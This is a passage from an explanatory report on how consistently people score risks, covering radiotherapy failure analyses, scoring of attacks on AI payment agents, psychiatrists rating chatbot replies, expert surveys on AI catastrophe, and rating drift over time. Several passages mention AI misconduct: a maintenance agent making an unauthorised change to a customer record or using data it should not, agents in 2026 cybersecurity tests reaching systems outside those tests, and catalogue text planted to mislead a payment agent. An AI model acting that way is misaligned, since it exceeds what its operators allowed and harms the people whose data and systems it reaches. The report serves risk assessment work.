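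Average scores hide disagreement between raters. Individual RPNs from the six raters ranged from 1 to 300, but the averages ranged only from 7 to 142. For the three physicists alone, individual RPNs ranged from 1 to 320 and averages from 2 to 207. Averaging nearly always narrows the range, so a narrower range doesn't prove that the raters disagreed.

### Two hospitals with the same machine

In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues (2021) compared two American cancer centres that used the same model of machine to irradiate a patient's whole body. Staff from both centres jointly listed 87 failures. A group of thirteen physicists, oncologists and radiation therapists then scored the failures.

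The two centres' top 20 failures, ranked by RPN, had six in common. If each centre had picked its 20 at random, they would have shared

$$\frac{20\times20}{87}\approx4.6$$

failures on average. The scores therefore brought the two centres' priorities hardly any closer together than chance would have.

Some of the disagreement probably reflected real differences in how the centres worked. For instance, a corrupt spreadsheet for calculating doses ranked first at one centre, where its detectability score averaged 5.8, compared with only 2.0 at the other. The raters were supposed to ignore existing quality checks, but Ahmed and colleagues suspect that some of them counted these anyway. Even raters who know the method may therefore make different assumptions about controls.

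Some oncologists and therapists also left factors blank because they didn't feel able to judge them, and only 46 of the 87 failures had complete scores from all 13 people. Physicists rated the most failures, so an average for "all staff" could come mainly from one profession without the final ranking showing it.

The largest gap between two professions shows how much these blanks can matter. It was over the risk of someone programming the wrong treatment time into the machine. At one centre, the therapists' average scores gave this failure an RPN of about 13, and the physicists' gave it 420. Both groups thought it would be serious. But the therapists put its frequency at 1 or 2 in 10,000 and thought staff would catch 99.99% of cases, while the physicists' scores meant a frequency of 0.5% to 1% and a detection rate of 95%. Ahmed and colleagues present this as a difference between professions,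 but the centre's published averages for this failure are possible only if just one of its three physicists scored it, so the 420 was probably one person's opinion.

Across both centres, the professions disagreed most about detectability. The highest average detectability score for any failure was 8.3 among physicists, 6.5 among therapists and 4.3 among oncologists. Each profession's highest average severity score was between 9 and 10.

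The physicists at one centre repeated the scoring about two years later. Their RPNs had fallen by 33 on average, but 16 of their original top 20 failures were still in the top 20. This was closer agreement than between the two centres, which had the same machine but shared only nine of their top 20 failures in the first round.

### Rewriting failures as concrete scenarios

Nine physicists from nine cancer centres in Ontario rated failures that could occur between planning a treatment and delivering it (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026, *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*). They first scored the failures alone, then discussed them, especially those with a standard deviation above 3 on any factor. Changing scores after the discussion was optional.

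Rangel and colleagues attribute much of the early disagreement to raters interpreting the failures differently. The group therefore rewrote the failures as concrete scenarios. For example, one entry in the final list describes a treatment plan that uses an older scan taken before the patient lost weight. The standard deviations of the scores fell after the rewrite.

This supports writing a precise description of a failure before anyone scores it, as with the agent's entry in the risk register. It doesn't show how much the wording alone helped, because the physicists also discussed the failures at the same time and removed duplicates, which cut the list from 46 to 37. They later expanded it to 63.

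Detectability remained the factor with the most disagreement after the discussion, even though the group had specified which checks to assume: a standard quality programme, a physicist's review of the patient's chart, and the therapists' checks before treatment. The physicists came from centres with different equipment and procedures, so they may have pictured these checks differently.

### Action Priority with real scores

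Rangel and colleagues also used the nine physicists' scores for the 63 failures to compare the RPN with Action Priority, the carmakers' lookup table. They first combined the scores in three ways. With Action Priority, they then selected every failure rated High or Medium. With the RPN, they selected the quarter of failures with the highest RPNs, plus any other failure with a severity of 8 or more.

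| Scores used for each failure | Selected by Action Priority | Selected by RPN and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Average on every factor | 8 | 24 |
| Highest on every factor | 38 | 30 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detectability | 7 | 30 |

Action Priority selected 8 failures using the average scores and 38 using the highest ones, while the other method selected 24 and 30. These counts don't fit well with Rangel and colleagues' conclusion that Action Priority appeared less sensitive to differences in scoring.

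The comparison is a little unfair to Action Priority. The top quarter of 63 failures is always 15 or 16 failures, however high the scores are, so only the severity rule can make the RPN selection much longer. The highest scores also combine the most pessimistic rating for each factor, and perhaps none of the nine physicists gave all of those ratings to the same failure. But using the highest scores instead of averages greatly changed how much work Action Priority recommended.

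Action Priority does have a different kind of stability, because its rating for a failure depends only on that failure's scores. Adding a new failure to the list can push another out of the top quarter by RPN, but it can't change the Action Priority of failures already there. Rangel and colleagues also report that selecting failures by RPN took more than twice as long.

In the third row of the table, RPN selected every failure that Action Priority selected, plus 23 others. Some of those 23 were very serious, such as the machine colliding with a patient, which had a severity of 9. Whether Action Priority is better for leaving them out depends on how much a hospital trusts their low scores on the other factors.

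None of this shows which method gives more consistent results between raters. To find out, someone would have to calculate each physicist's Action Priority ratings separately and count how often they match. Rangel and colleagues don't report this, although the physicists' individual scores would make it possible.

### Which factors agree least

Raters have agreed least about detectability. It caused the most disagreement between the professions in the study by Ahmed and colleagues and between the hospitals in the study by Rangel and colleagues, and agreement on it fell sharply when therapists joined the physicists in Singapore. This is probably because people see different checks in their jobs. A therapist who watches the patient on a screen knows how easily staff would spot the patient moving, while a physicist may know more about calculation errors that nobody at the machine can see. An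 AI agent's engineer, security analyst and lawyer probably differ at least as much in what they know about its controls.

Severity usually has the best agreement, although the two London teams differed significantly on it. Agreement on occurrence usually falls between severity and detectability. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, two groups scored the same failures, one after full FMEA training with group discussions and the other after a short introduction. Their scores differed significantly for 8% of the failures on occurrence, 5% on detectability and 5% on the risk priority number (RPN).

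That is the most favourable result among these studies, and it suggests that a short introduction may be enough for people who already know the work. Members of both groups had used the technique for at least three years. But the result doesn't mean that the two groups gave the same scores for the other 95% of the failures, because a difference is significant only if it is large compared with the variation within the groups, and even large differences may not be detected in small groups. The group with less training gave most of the failures higher RPNs, and its scores varied more.

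There is less evidence from industry, but Dalosto's four FMEAs support the same conclusion. He and the hospital researchers could study disagreement only because they had separate scores to compare.

Many teams don't keep individual scores. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failures independently, but the team then discussed the differences until it agreed, and kept no formal record of those differences. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues carried out eight FMEAs in a Finnish children's hospital by consensus, without individual scores.

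### Finding the failures

The London study is the only one of these in which two teams listed the failures separately, so only it can show whether people differ more in finding failures or in scoring them. The two kinds of disagreement can't be measured in the same unit, but their effects on the teams' priorities can be compared.

The two teams' top-five lists had no failures in common. Of the ten failures, seven were missing from the other team's full list, and three were on it but ranked below the top five. In this case, the teams' priorities differed more because they identified different failures than because they scored the same failures differently.

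This comparison covers only one pair of teams, and they would have had more failures in common if their lists had been matched more loosely. Shebl sometimes had to match one broad failure on one team's list with two or three narrower ones on the other's.

An agreement study that gives every rater the same written cases can't show whether the raters have overlooked a failure. The company's five raters could score the agent's unauthorised change identically and still miss a failure that another team would have put first. To test for this, the company would need two groups to independently list what the agent could do wrong before anyone gives a score.

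## How consistently people rate AI failures

Agreement among people rating AI failures has ranged from high to very low. Aviv and colleagues found that pairs of raters put attacks on an AI payment system in the same severity band 92% of the time. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score chatbot replies, and the scores for likelihood of harm had a single-rater ICC of only 0.16. The raters' instructions probably explain more of this gap than the raters themselves do. The payment raters used a rubric that had already settled most of the points on which people differ, while the psychiatrists had to settle many of those points themselves.

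### A severity score built from 21 answers

Aviv and colleagues studied the April 2026 version of the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules from Google that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. No complete public deployment existed, so they had no record of real attacks to consult. They listed 48 possible attacks and scored them with the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS).

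AIVSS starts from CVSS, the usual scoring system for software vulnerabilities. A rater answers 11 questions about how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and what damage would follow, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The rater then judges ten features of AI agents that could make the attack worse, such as autonomy, tool use, memory and opacity. Each feature gets 0 if it plays no part in the attack, 0.5 if it plays some part, and 1 if it is fully present. These ten values add up to a second score from 0 to 10, called AARS. The final score is

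$$\text{AIVSS}=\frac{\text{CVSS}+\text{AARS}}{2}\times\text{ThM}\times\text{MF},$$

rounded to one decimal place. ThM reflects how far the attack has got in practice, and Aviv and colleagues set it at 0.97 because they were assessing demonstrations rather than real attacks. MF reflects existing defences, and they set it at 1, meaning none. A score up to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and anything above that is Critical.

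In one attack, a criminal plants text in a shop's catalogue, and the text misleads the agent before the agent prepares the payment for signing. The attack has a CVSS score of 8.3 and an AARS of 6.5, which gives an overall score of 7.2, rated High.

One person scored the whole catalogue. To see whether others would reach the same bands, Aviv and colleagues recruited eight raters from universities and companies and gave each two practice cases. The test used 25 attacks. All eight raters scored the same five, and each also scored one of two batches of ten. The raters only answered the 21 questions, and the researchers worked out the bands from their answers.

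The raters' answers led to the original band in 111 of 120 cases. Agreement on the bands was 0.984 by Gwet's AC2 and 0.802 by Krippendorff's alpha (95% confidence interval for alpha: 0.520 to 0.978). The lower end of that interval is well above the psychiatrists' level of agreement.

### Why the bands matched

The raters had little to interpret. The questionnaire described how the agents and tools in each case were connected. The rubric assigned each attacker's goal to a type of damage, so blocking a legitimate payment, for example, counted as harm to availability. It also reserved the "self-modification" feature for attacks in which the agent can change its own code, prompt or settings. The raters didn't have to decide which defences to assume or estimate how often criminals would try the attack. The five people rating the company's maintenance agent would have had much less to argue about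 with a rubric like this.

The bands are also wide enough to hide large disagreements. With a CVSS score of 8.3, every AARS from 0 to 6 produces a Medium rating. One rater could decide that none of the ten agent features mattered, another could find six of them fully present, and their ratings would count as perfect agreement. The published agreement figures are for the bands, so they don't show how often the raters gave the same 21 answers.

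Near the edge of a band, small differences can change the rating. If a rater lowers one feature of the catalogue attack from 1 to 0.5, the score drops from 7.2 to 6.9 and the rating from High to Medium. All eight raters scored this attack, and Aviv and colleagues deliberately included others close to the High threshold, so wide bands can't fully explain the agreement between raters.

A third possibility is that most of the attacks fell in one band, which would make matches easy. Only 8 of the 48 in the catalogue reach High. The published figures allow a rough check for the 25 in the test. About 7.7% of pairs disagreed. If nearly all of these were one band apart, the observed disagreement in the formula for alpha is about 0.077, and the disagreement expected by chance must have been

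$$D_e=\frac{D_o}{1-\alpha}\approx\frac{0.077}{0.198}\approx0.39.$$

That would fit a split of about 74% and 26% between two neighbouring bands, or about 80% in the middle of three bands with 10% on either side. Two people who assigned bands at random in those proportions would match 61% to 66% of the time. The raters matched 92% of the time, so the uneven split explains only part of their agreement. It has a larger effect on the AC2 of 0.984, which also includes generous partial credit for near misses. Alpha is the better guide here, but 25 attacks are too few to show whether agreement was mediocre or excellent.

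The rubric also settled some disputes about values by building one answer into the formula. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and none of the ten agent features gets an AIVSS score of 4.9, which is only Medium. Someone could reasonably object that a stolen payment does the same damage whether or not the agent had a memory. Eight raters who all held that view would still produce the same bands, so their objection would not appear in the agreement statistics.

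### Fixed rules still need a rater

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to leave even less to the rater's judgment. An assessor inspects records that a software project already produces, such as build logs, dependency lists and vulnerability scans, and rates the strength of each security control from 0 to 3. A program then applies fixed rules based on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, to rate each technique's feasibility from 0 to 3. Impact comes from a separate setting.

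Huang and colleagues prove mathematically that the program always gives a result within the scale, and that strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible. The proof covers only what happens after assessors have chosen the control scores. Huang and colleagues also claim that, for a fixed rubric and a fixed version of the project, the records fully determine those scores. This claim seems too strong, because a person still has to read the records and choose a number. If one assessor gives a control a 1 and another gives it a 2, the program will process both correctly and may return different answers.

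Two people picking levels at random on a four-level scale like this would match 25% of the time and land within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. A high share of ratings within one level of each other is therefore weak evidence that assessors can tell a strong control from a weak one.

Some disagreements about controls will also have no effect on the worst-case result. Huang and colleagues tested their rules on five open-source AI projects by raising the scores for a chosen set of controls to 3. The overall index fell from 198 to 184 in one project and from 324 to 266 in another, but the worst-case techniques stayed just as feasible because they depended on other controls that were missing. Two assessors could therefore disagree about every control in the chosen set and still report the same worst case.

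Neither this method nor AIVSS, as Aviv and colleagues used it, estimates how often a failure will happen. Huang and colleagues say that feasibility is not a likelihood. Both methods also assume an attacker, but there was no attacker when the company's agent changed the customer record. Good agreement on these scores would therefore be weak evidence that the engineer and the lawyer can agree on how many similar incidents to expect.

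### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from attention deficit disorder to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Two factors, the severity of the harm a reply could cause and the likelihood that someone would act on harmful content, resemble those in a risk register. Before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

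| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All eight factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Across all eight factors, only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores made them more reliable, but the averages for harm were still not very reliable.

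The severity scores were closer together than the low ICC suggests. They deviated by about half a point or less on average for each of the four models. The ICC is low partly because the replies got similar scores. The raters were far apart on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a reply explains the limits of a chatbot. One psychiatrist, Rater C, averaged 2.1 and another, Rater A, averaged 3.8.

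Even by a simple count of matches, agreement was much lower than in the payment study. Raters A and C gave the same score 33% of the time across all factors. They were probably the least similar pair, and they chose from five levels rather than a few wide bands. But each score was a direct judgment, with no formula applied afterwards that could reduce the differences.

The psychiatrists also seem to have treated severity and likelihood as almost the same thing, since the two scores correlated at 0.914. Some correlation is natural if the worst replies are also the most persuasive. Jafari and colleagues think the raters relied on an overall impression of risk. If so, multiplying severity by likelihood would count that impression twice.

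Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects, especially replies about suicide and self-harm. Their figures only partly support this. The average deviation was 0.602 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for those that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. It was lowest, at 0.461, for replies that might punish behaviour related to attention deficit disorder. The difference between suicide and attention deficit disorder is statistically significant, but it is only about 0.14 points. When the researchers grouped the messages by severity, disagreement was greatest for the most severe ones, but slightly greater for the mildest than for the moderate ones.

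Some of this disagreement may have little to do with AI. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder, and a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. The psychiatrists in those trials assessed real patients, while the psychiatrists rating AI replies had only a message and a reply, and could not find out what the user did next.

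### Different principles or different rules

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different principles, and that averaging their scores therefore gives a result none of them would defend. In interviews after the scoring, Rater A said they always asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether a reply would encourage the person to seek help. Rater C looked for cultural context and wanted the chatbot to be explicit about what it was.

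The scores partly fit these accounts. Rater A was the most generous, with an average of 4.19, and Rater C the strictest, with 3.64. On boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of the replies, including 96% of those that Rater A gave a 4. Rater C explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

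This is good evidence that the disagreement was systematic, but weaker evidence that better scales couldn't have reduced it. If the anchor for a 4 had been "the reply says that it comes from an AI", raters A and C would have agreed on nearly every reply, because anyone can check whether that sentence is there. They might still have disagreed about whether chatbots *should* include it, but that is for whoever writes the scale to decide.

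The negative alpha of −0.203 isn't conclusive either, because a constant difference in strictness between raters is enough to make alpha negative. Jafari and colleagues interpret the result as structured disagreement worse than chance, and say that when one rater scored high, others scored low. But if one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, alpha is close to −1, although the raters never reacted to any reply in opposite ways. Two scores for the same reply always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the whole study differ only about half the time, because both often come from the same rater.

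Part of the evidence for Rater C's outlook also depends on which way the harm scales run. Jafari and colleagues first say that 5 is the best score on every factor, but later treat high scores for harm as meaning *more* harm. Rater C averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. The researchers take these scores to mean that Rater C thought nearly all the replies were dangerous, and present this as part of a consistently demanding attitude. But if 5 is the best score, Rater C thought nearly all the replies were safe and was the most relaxed of the three raters about harm.

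The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have found principles to justify scores they had given for simpler reasons. With only three raters, it is also hard to tell whether a rater's approach reflects a school of thought or personal habit. Jafari and colleagues accept that longer training might have made the scores look more consistent, but doubt it would have removed the underlying differences. They are probably right about some of these differences, such as how much risk to accept to keep a distressed person talking.

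### Experts on catastrophic harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and covers much broader risks. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and gave detailed ratings only for risks within their expertise. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

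They didn't choose a single score for severity. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm for the next five years, so someone could put 60% on "substantial" and 5% on "catastrophic". The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
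| 2, minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Distributions preserve information that a single score would lose. If one expert is certain of level 3, and another puts 20% on level 1, 60% on level 3 and 20% on level 5, both have an average of 3, but only the second thinks a catastrophe is possible. When the panel assumed that nobody takes extra measures against AI risks, it gave the five most severe risks almost identical average severities, between 3.44 and 3.49, but average probabilities of catastrophe that ranged from 12.8% for false information to 21.5%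 for dangerous capabilities.

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, while their probabilities for catastrophe differed sharply. The confidence intervals give a sense of how sharply. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval for the average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. About 120 experts had listed this risk within their expertise. If they all answered, the standard deviation of their individual estimates was about

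$$\frac{26.4-16.9}{2\times1.96}\times\sqrt{120}\approx27$$

percentage points. With an average of 21.5% and no possible values below zero, a spread that wide suggests that many experts gave figures close to zero and some gave figures above 50%. The narrow-looking interval says how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how closely its members agreed.

Saeri and colleagues link this disagreement to missing base rates, the frequencies of past cases that people can use as a starting point. Cybercrime has such a record, but there are no recorded catastrophes caused by AI systems pursuing their own goals. The explanation is plausible, but a partial record, such as that of ordinary computer crime, may not help people much in estimating how likely AI is to help someone kill a million people. The category "weapons and cyberattacks" includes AI-written malware, yet the same rough calculation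 for its 84 experts gives a standard deviation of about 29 points.

The experts' comments suggest that the scale itself is another cause. One expert described losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently because five such years add up to $100 billion. An expert who pictured a single $100 billion loss would give a much lower probability for the same expected damage. The scale also puts election interference at the same level as a $10,000 loss, so an expert who thinks mainly about democracy may give a different score from one who thinks mainly about money. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They also note a gap in the financial scale, where a $50 billion loss falls between severe and catastrophic.

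The panel also rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. By this test, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Extreme cases may be clearer, but the test also favours them. A median of 5 on a five-point scale requires at least half of the experts to choose 5, which is close to the 60% threshold, while a median of 3 can occur with far fewer experts choosing 3.

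The experts' final ratings were no longer independent, because each expert had seen the others' answers. Comments show that some experts changed their minds, including one who rated the responsibility of governments and regulators higher after reflection. Another kept a rating that differed from the group's. The comments can't show how far the panel as a whole moved between rounds. The experts' earlier answers were also already filled in, which may have encouraged them to leave those answers unchanged.

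Saeri and colleagues give several reasons for caution about the probabilities. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and earlier research found that such specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. Some had volunteered, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. A company can't use these probabilities to predict how one maintenance agent will behave, but they show how much knowledgeable people can disagree when no past cases limit their estimates.

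### Facts, values and wording

People may give different scores because they disagree about what will happen, what matters, or what the question means. These disagreements look the same in an agreement statistic, but each would need to be resolved differently.

| Disagreement over | Example from the studies | Example from the company | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How likely AI is to cause a million deaths by 2030 | How often a blocked job leads the agent to use data it shouldn't | Evidence |
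| Values | Whether a chatbot should risk a blunt warning that drives a user away | How much a customer's loss of privacy matters compared with the company's repair bill | A decision about priorities |
| Wording | Whether $100 billion means one event or a five-year total | Whether a failed attempt counts as a case | A clearer anchor |

Saeri and colleagues make part of this distinction. They regard disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely empirical, meaning better evidence could settle it, and disagreement about who is responsible as largely normative, meaning it depends on values. Their experts' comments suggest more of a mixture. One expert rejected the panel's view that users are highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, arguing that users suffer the harm but developers and the companies running the systems are exposed to attack. More data on attacks wouldn't settle that dispute,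 because it is about what "vulnerable" means.

Questions about responsibility can also depend on facts. One expert couldn't see how to hold the companies that supply computing infrastructure responsible for discrimination without giving up privacy. Another held them highly responsible because they decide which models to offer and how much to charge for checks on bias. The two may weigh privacy differently, but they also seem to disagree about how much these companies control.

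People can understand all the words in a rating question and still interpret it differently. An expert who rated the risk that AI works less well for some groups asked whether to count all the harm or only the extra harm compared with not using AI. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that has worked worse for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the realistic alternative is an expensive test that the same patients couldn't get, the extra harm from the formula may be small. Two doctors could agree on the number of deaths and still choose different levels of harm because one counts all the harm and the other counts only the extra harm.

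The results differ so much partly because the studies left different things for raters to judge. Aviv and colleagues fixed the facts of each case, defined the terms, and built the value judgments into a formula, so their raters had only narrow technical questions to answer. Jafari and colleagues gave their raters identical replies but let them decide what a good reply does. The experts in the survey had to judge unknown facts on a scale with ambiguous limits, so even those with the same values could have given very different ratings.

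A company can partly separate the causes of a disagreement by changing one thing at a time. If the engineer and the lawyer disagree about the impact of the agent's actions, it can tell both to assume that 1 incident in 100 deletes the database. If their scores move closer, they mainly disagreed about how often that happens. If not, the company can ask each which harms they counted. A lawyer who included customers' distress and an engineer who counted only repair costs may have read the anchor differently, or they may both have read it correctly and disagree about what the company owes its customers.

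### Detectability and velocity

These studies cover at most two of the scheme's four factors. Neither the psychiatrists nor the experts in the survey rated how hard a failure would be to notice or how quickly its harm would arrive. Because the survey used a five-year period, it did not distinguish a disaster that takes ten seconds from one that takes four years. Huang and colleagues' method produces levels only for feasibility and impact. AIVSS includes opacity, which is related to detectability, among its ten agent features, but an opaque agent can still cause a failure that everyone notices at once. The final score also combines opacity with 20 other answers, so agreement on the bands does not show whether raters agreed on opacity.

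The closest evidence on how consistently people rate detectability is still the disagreement among radiotherapy staff, and there is no evidence even that close for velocity. This lack of evidence matters to the company because detectability and velocity account for most of the difference between its engineer's rating of 24 and its security analyst's 80.

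## Re-rating over time and separating the causes of drift

Six months after the incident, the company asks the same five raters to score the agent again. Their average likelihood score has risen from 2.6 to 3.6. The risk manager has to tell the board whether the agent has become more dangerous.

A risk register can show the same rise from 2.6 to 3.6 for different reasons, and the risk itself may not have risen. The raters may judge differently because they have forgotten how they read the anchors or have been reading about rogue AI. Someone may have rewritten an anchor, which changes what the scale means. Or the agent or its surroundings may have changed, for example because the supplier has updated the model or the company has assigned harder jobs. Of these three causes, only a change in the agent or its surroundings reflects a change in the risk. New evidence about an unchanged agent can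 be grouped with it for practical purposes, since it tells the company something new about the risk.

### The same raters nine months later

The best evidence on how much raters themselves change comes from software security. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 people who score software vulnerabilities with CVSS at work. They had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. The survey used CVSS 3.1, which has eight questions. Each participant read short descriptions of four known vulnerabilities, and most said they often rated similar vulnerabilities at work.

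The participants still disagreed a lot. One flaw lets an attacker take over the Chrome browser with a malicious image inside a PDF. About 70% of the participants who rated it said the attack came over the network, which is the official answer, and 30% said it was local. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, the official answer is "local", but about 40% chose "network". Wunder and colleagues note that raters have to piece together the guidance on this point from several documents.

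The split over Chrome changes the final score by only one point. The official answers for the Chrome and Acrobat flaws differ on the disputed question but match on the other seven. Chrome scores 8.8 and Acrobat scores 7.8, and both scores count as High.

The participants had particular trouble with "scope", which asks whether a flaw in one component affects others beyond its security boundary. For every flaw where the researchers examined this question, about 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people, you get "10 coin tosses". Since the split was about the same for each flaw, the answers probably depended more on how people understood the question than on what they were rating.

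Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often people gave the official answers. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of the participants had never read them. One participant admitted to picking an arbitrary answer to force the score down to Low. Working backwards from the rating they want lets people change a factor score without new evidence about that factor.

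Nine months later, the researchers contacted the 115 participants who had agreed to a follow-up, and 59 responded. Each rated two flaws from the first survey again, along with two unfamiliar ones that served as distractors. This time, 68% of them gave a different severity rating, such as Medium instead of High. That figure counts people, and each person had two chances to change. Counting the individual ratings gives a milder result:

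| Flaw | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a web page | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server that reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for a login cookie | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| All four | 67 | 24 | 27 |

So 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed, or 43%. If every rating had a 43% chance of changing, independently of the others, the share of people with at least one change would be

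$$1-0.57^2\approx68\%,$$

which matches the published figure.

The flaws and the version of CVSS were the same both times, and these scores are supposed to describe qualities of a flaw that stay constant, so the changes came from the raters. 27 ratings went up and 24 went down, which nearly cancelled out. A company that had one person re-rate each flaw would have seen a change in 43% of its entries, even though the flaws had not changed. If it had averaged many people's ratings, it would probably have seen very little change.

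The study covers only the severity of known software flaws, so it can't show how stable ratings of likelihood, detectability or velocity are. The participants who returned to rate the flaws again were also volunteers. Ratings of new AI failures are probably no more stable, since these participants were scoring familiar kinds of flaw. But an AI incident may be more memorable, and people who remember their old score may repeat it.

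### Fixed cases

Averaging removes random changes, but it doesn't help if all the raters become more worried at once. To measure that, the company can have them re-rate some cases that can't change:

1. The company picks about ten fixed cases from its agreement study and freezes the evidence, so that nobody adds to the one-page accounts. Some should involve AI agents and some should not. Most should start near the middle of the scale, because a case that already averages 4.8 has almost no room to rise.
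2. At each re-rating, the raters get the fixed cases and the live risks in the same format and in random order. They don't see their earlier scores, and nobody tells them which cases are fixed.
3. Every version of the scale has a number, which goes into the register beside each score. When an anchor changes, the raters score the fixed cases with both the old and the new version on the same day.
4. For every live score that moves, the rater writes down what evidence moved it and when that evidence appeared.

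The blinding will never be perfect, because the engineer will recognise the agent's entry. It matters more that the raters don't recognise the fixed cases, so these should come from other companies and carry no dates.

In the example, the agent's average for likelihood rose by 1.0. Say that the average for the ten fixed cases rose from 2.9 to 3.3 on the same scale. Nothing about those cases has changed, so the raters must have. If their drift affected the agent's score equally, the real change is

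$$(3.6-2.6)-(3.3-2.9)=1.0-0.4=0.6.$$

A new version of the scale would add one more step. Suppose the agent's 3.6 was scored with rewritten anchors, and the fixed cases averaged 3.3 with the old anchors and 3.5 with the new ones. The new wording would then account for another 0.2, leaving 0.4 for real change.

### Does drift affect both alike?

The subtraction assumes that the live risk's rating drifted as much as the average fixed case. The company should test this, starting by looking at the fixed cases separately. For example, four of the ten might involve AI agents and have risen by 0.85 on average, while the other six rose by only 0.1. The overall average is still 0.4, but the agent cases are the better comparison for a live risk about an agent. Subtracting their average instead would leave a real change of just 0.15.

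Even that answer could be wrong. If only the ratings for agent cases rose, the raters may have become more alarmed about agents, or they may have learned something true about agents that isn't in the frozen accounts. If they learned something, subtracting 0.85 discards real information. The company can tell raters to use only the evidence in front of them, but people can't unlearn what they know. Written reasons help because the company can check a specific report that a rater names, but it can't check a statement like "I'm more worried than I was."

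The company can also test the method by taking a fixed case with a likelihood of 2 or 3 and multiplying the number of jobs by ten. Each band on the agent's likelihood scale covers a tenfold range, so the score should rise by one point more than the scores for the unaltered cases. If it rises by only 0.3, the raters are paying too little attention to the evidence, and a small change in a live score is weak evidence about the risk.

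Finally, the remaining 0.6 could be noise. If the change in one person's score for one case has a standard deviation of 0.8 points when nothing has happened, and these changes are independent, the standard error for five raters and ten fixed cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{5}+\frac{0.8^2}{50}}\approx0.38.$$

The 95% margin is then about ±0.7, so the real change could be zero. Twenty raters would reduce the margin to about ±0.4, but few companies have twenty people who know the agent well. For a single risk, the written evidence will usually be more useful than the subtraction. The subtraction works better for a whole register, where it can show that scores have generally crept up.

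### What the 2026 incidents should have changed

In 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests reached systems outside the tests. These incidents gave people who rate AI agents a reason to review their scores.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures, and left its assessment of the risk from automated AI research at "low". This is a good example for a risk register, because Anthropic tied a change in one rating to one named piece of evidence. However, the new label doesn't show whether Anthropic thought harm had become more probable or was just less sure than before, which a range would have shown.

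For the company's maintenance agent, the incidents bear on the four factors very differently:

| Factor | Should the score move? | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Perhaps up a little | Whether the agents had similar models, instructions and access |
| Impact | Not for the event as defined | Whether the company's agent can reach outside systems too |
| Detectability | Only if checks like the company's failed | How the testers found out, and how long it took |
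| Velocity | No | None, since the company's billing cycle hasn't changed |

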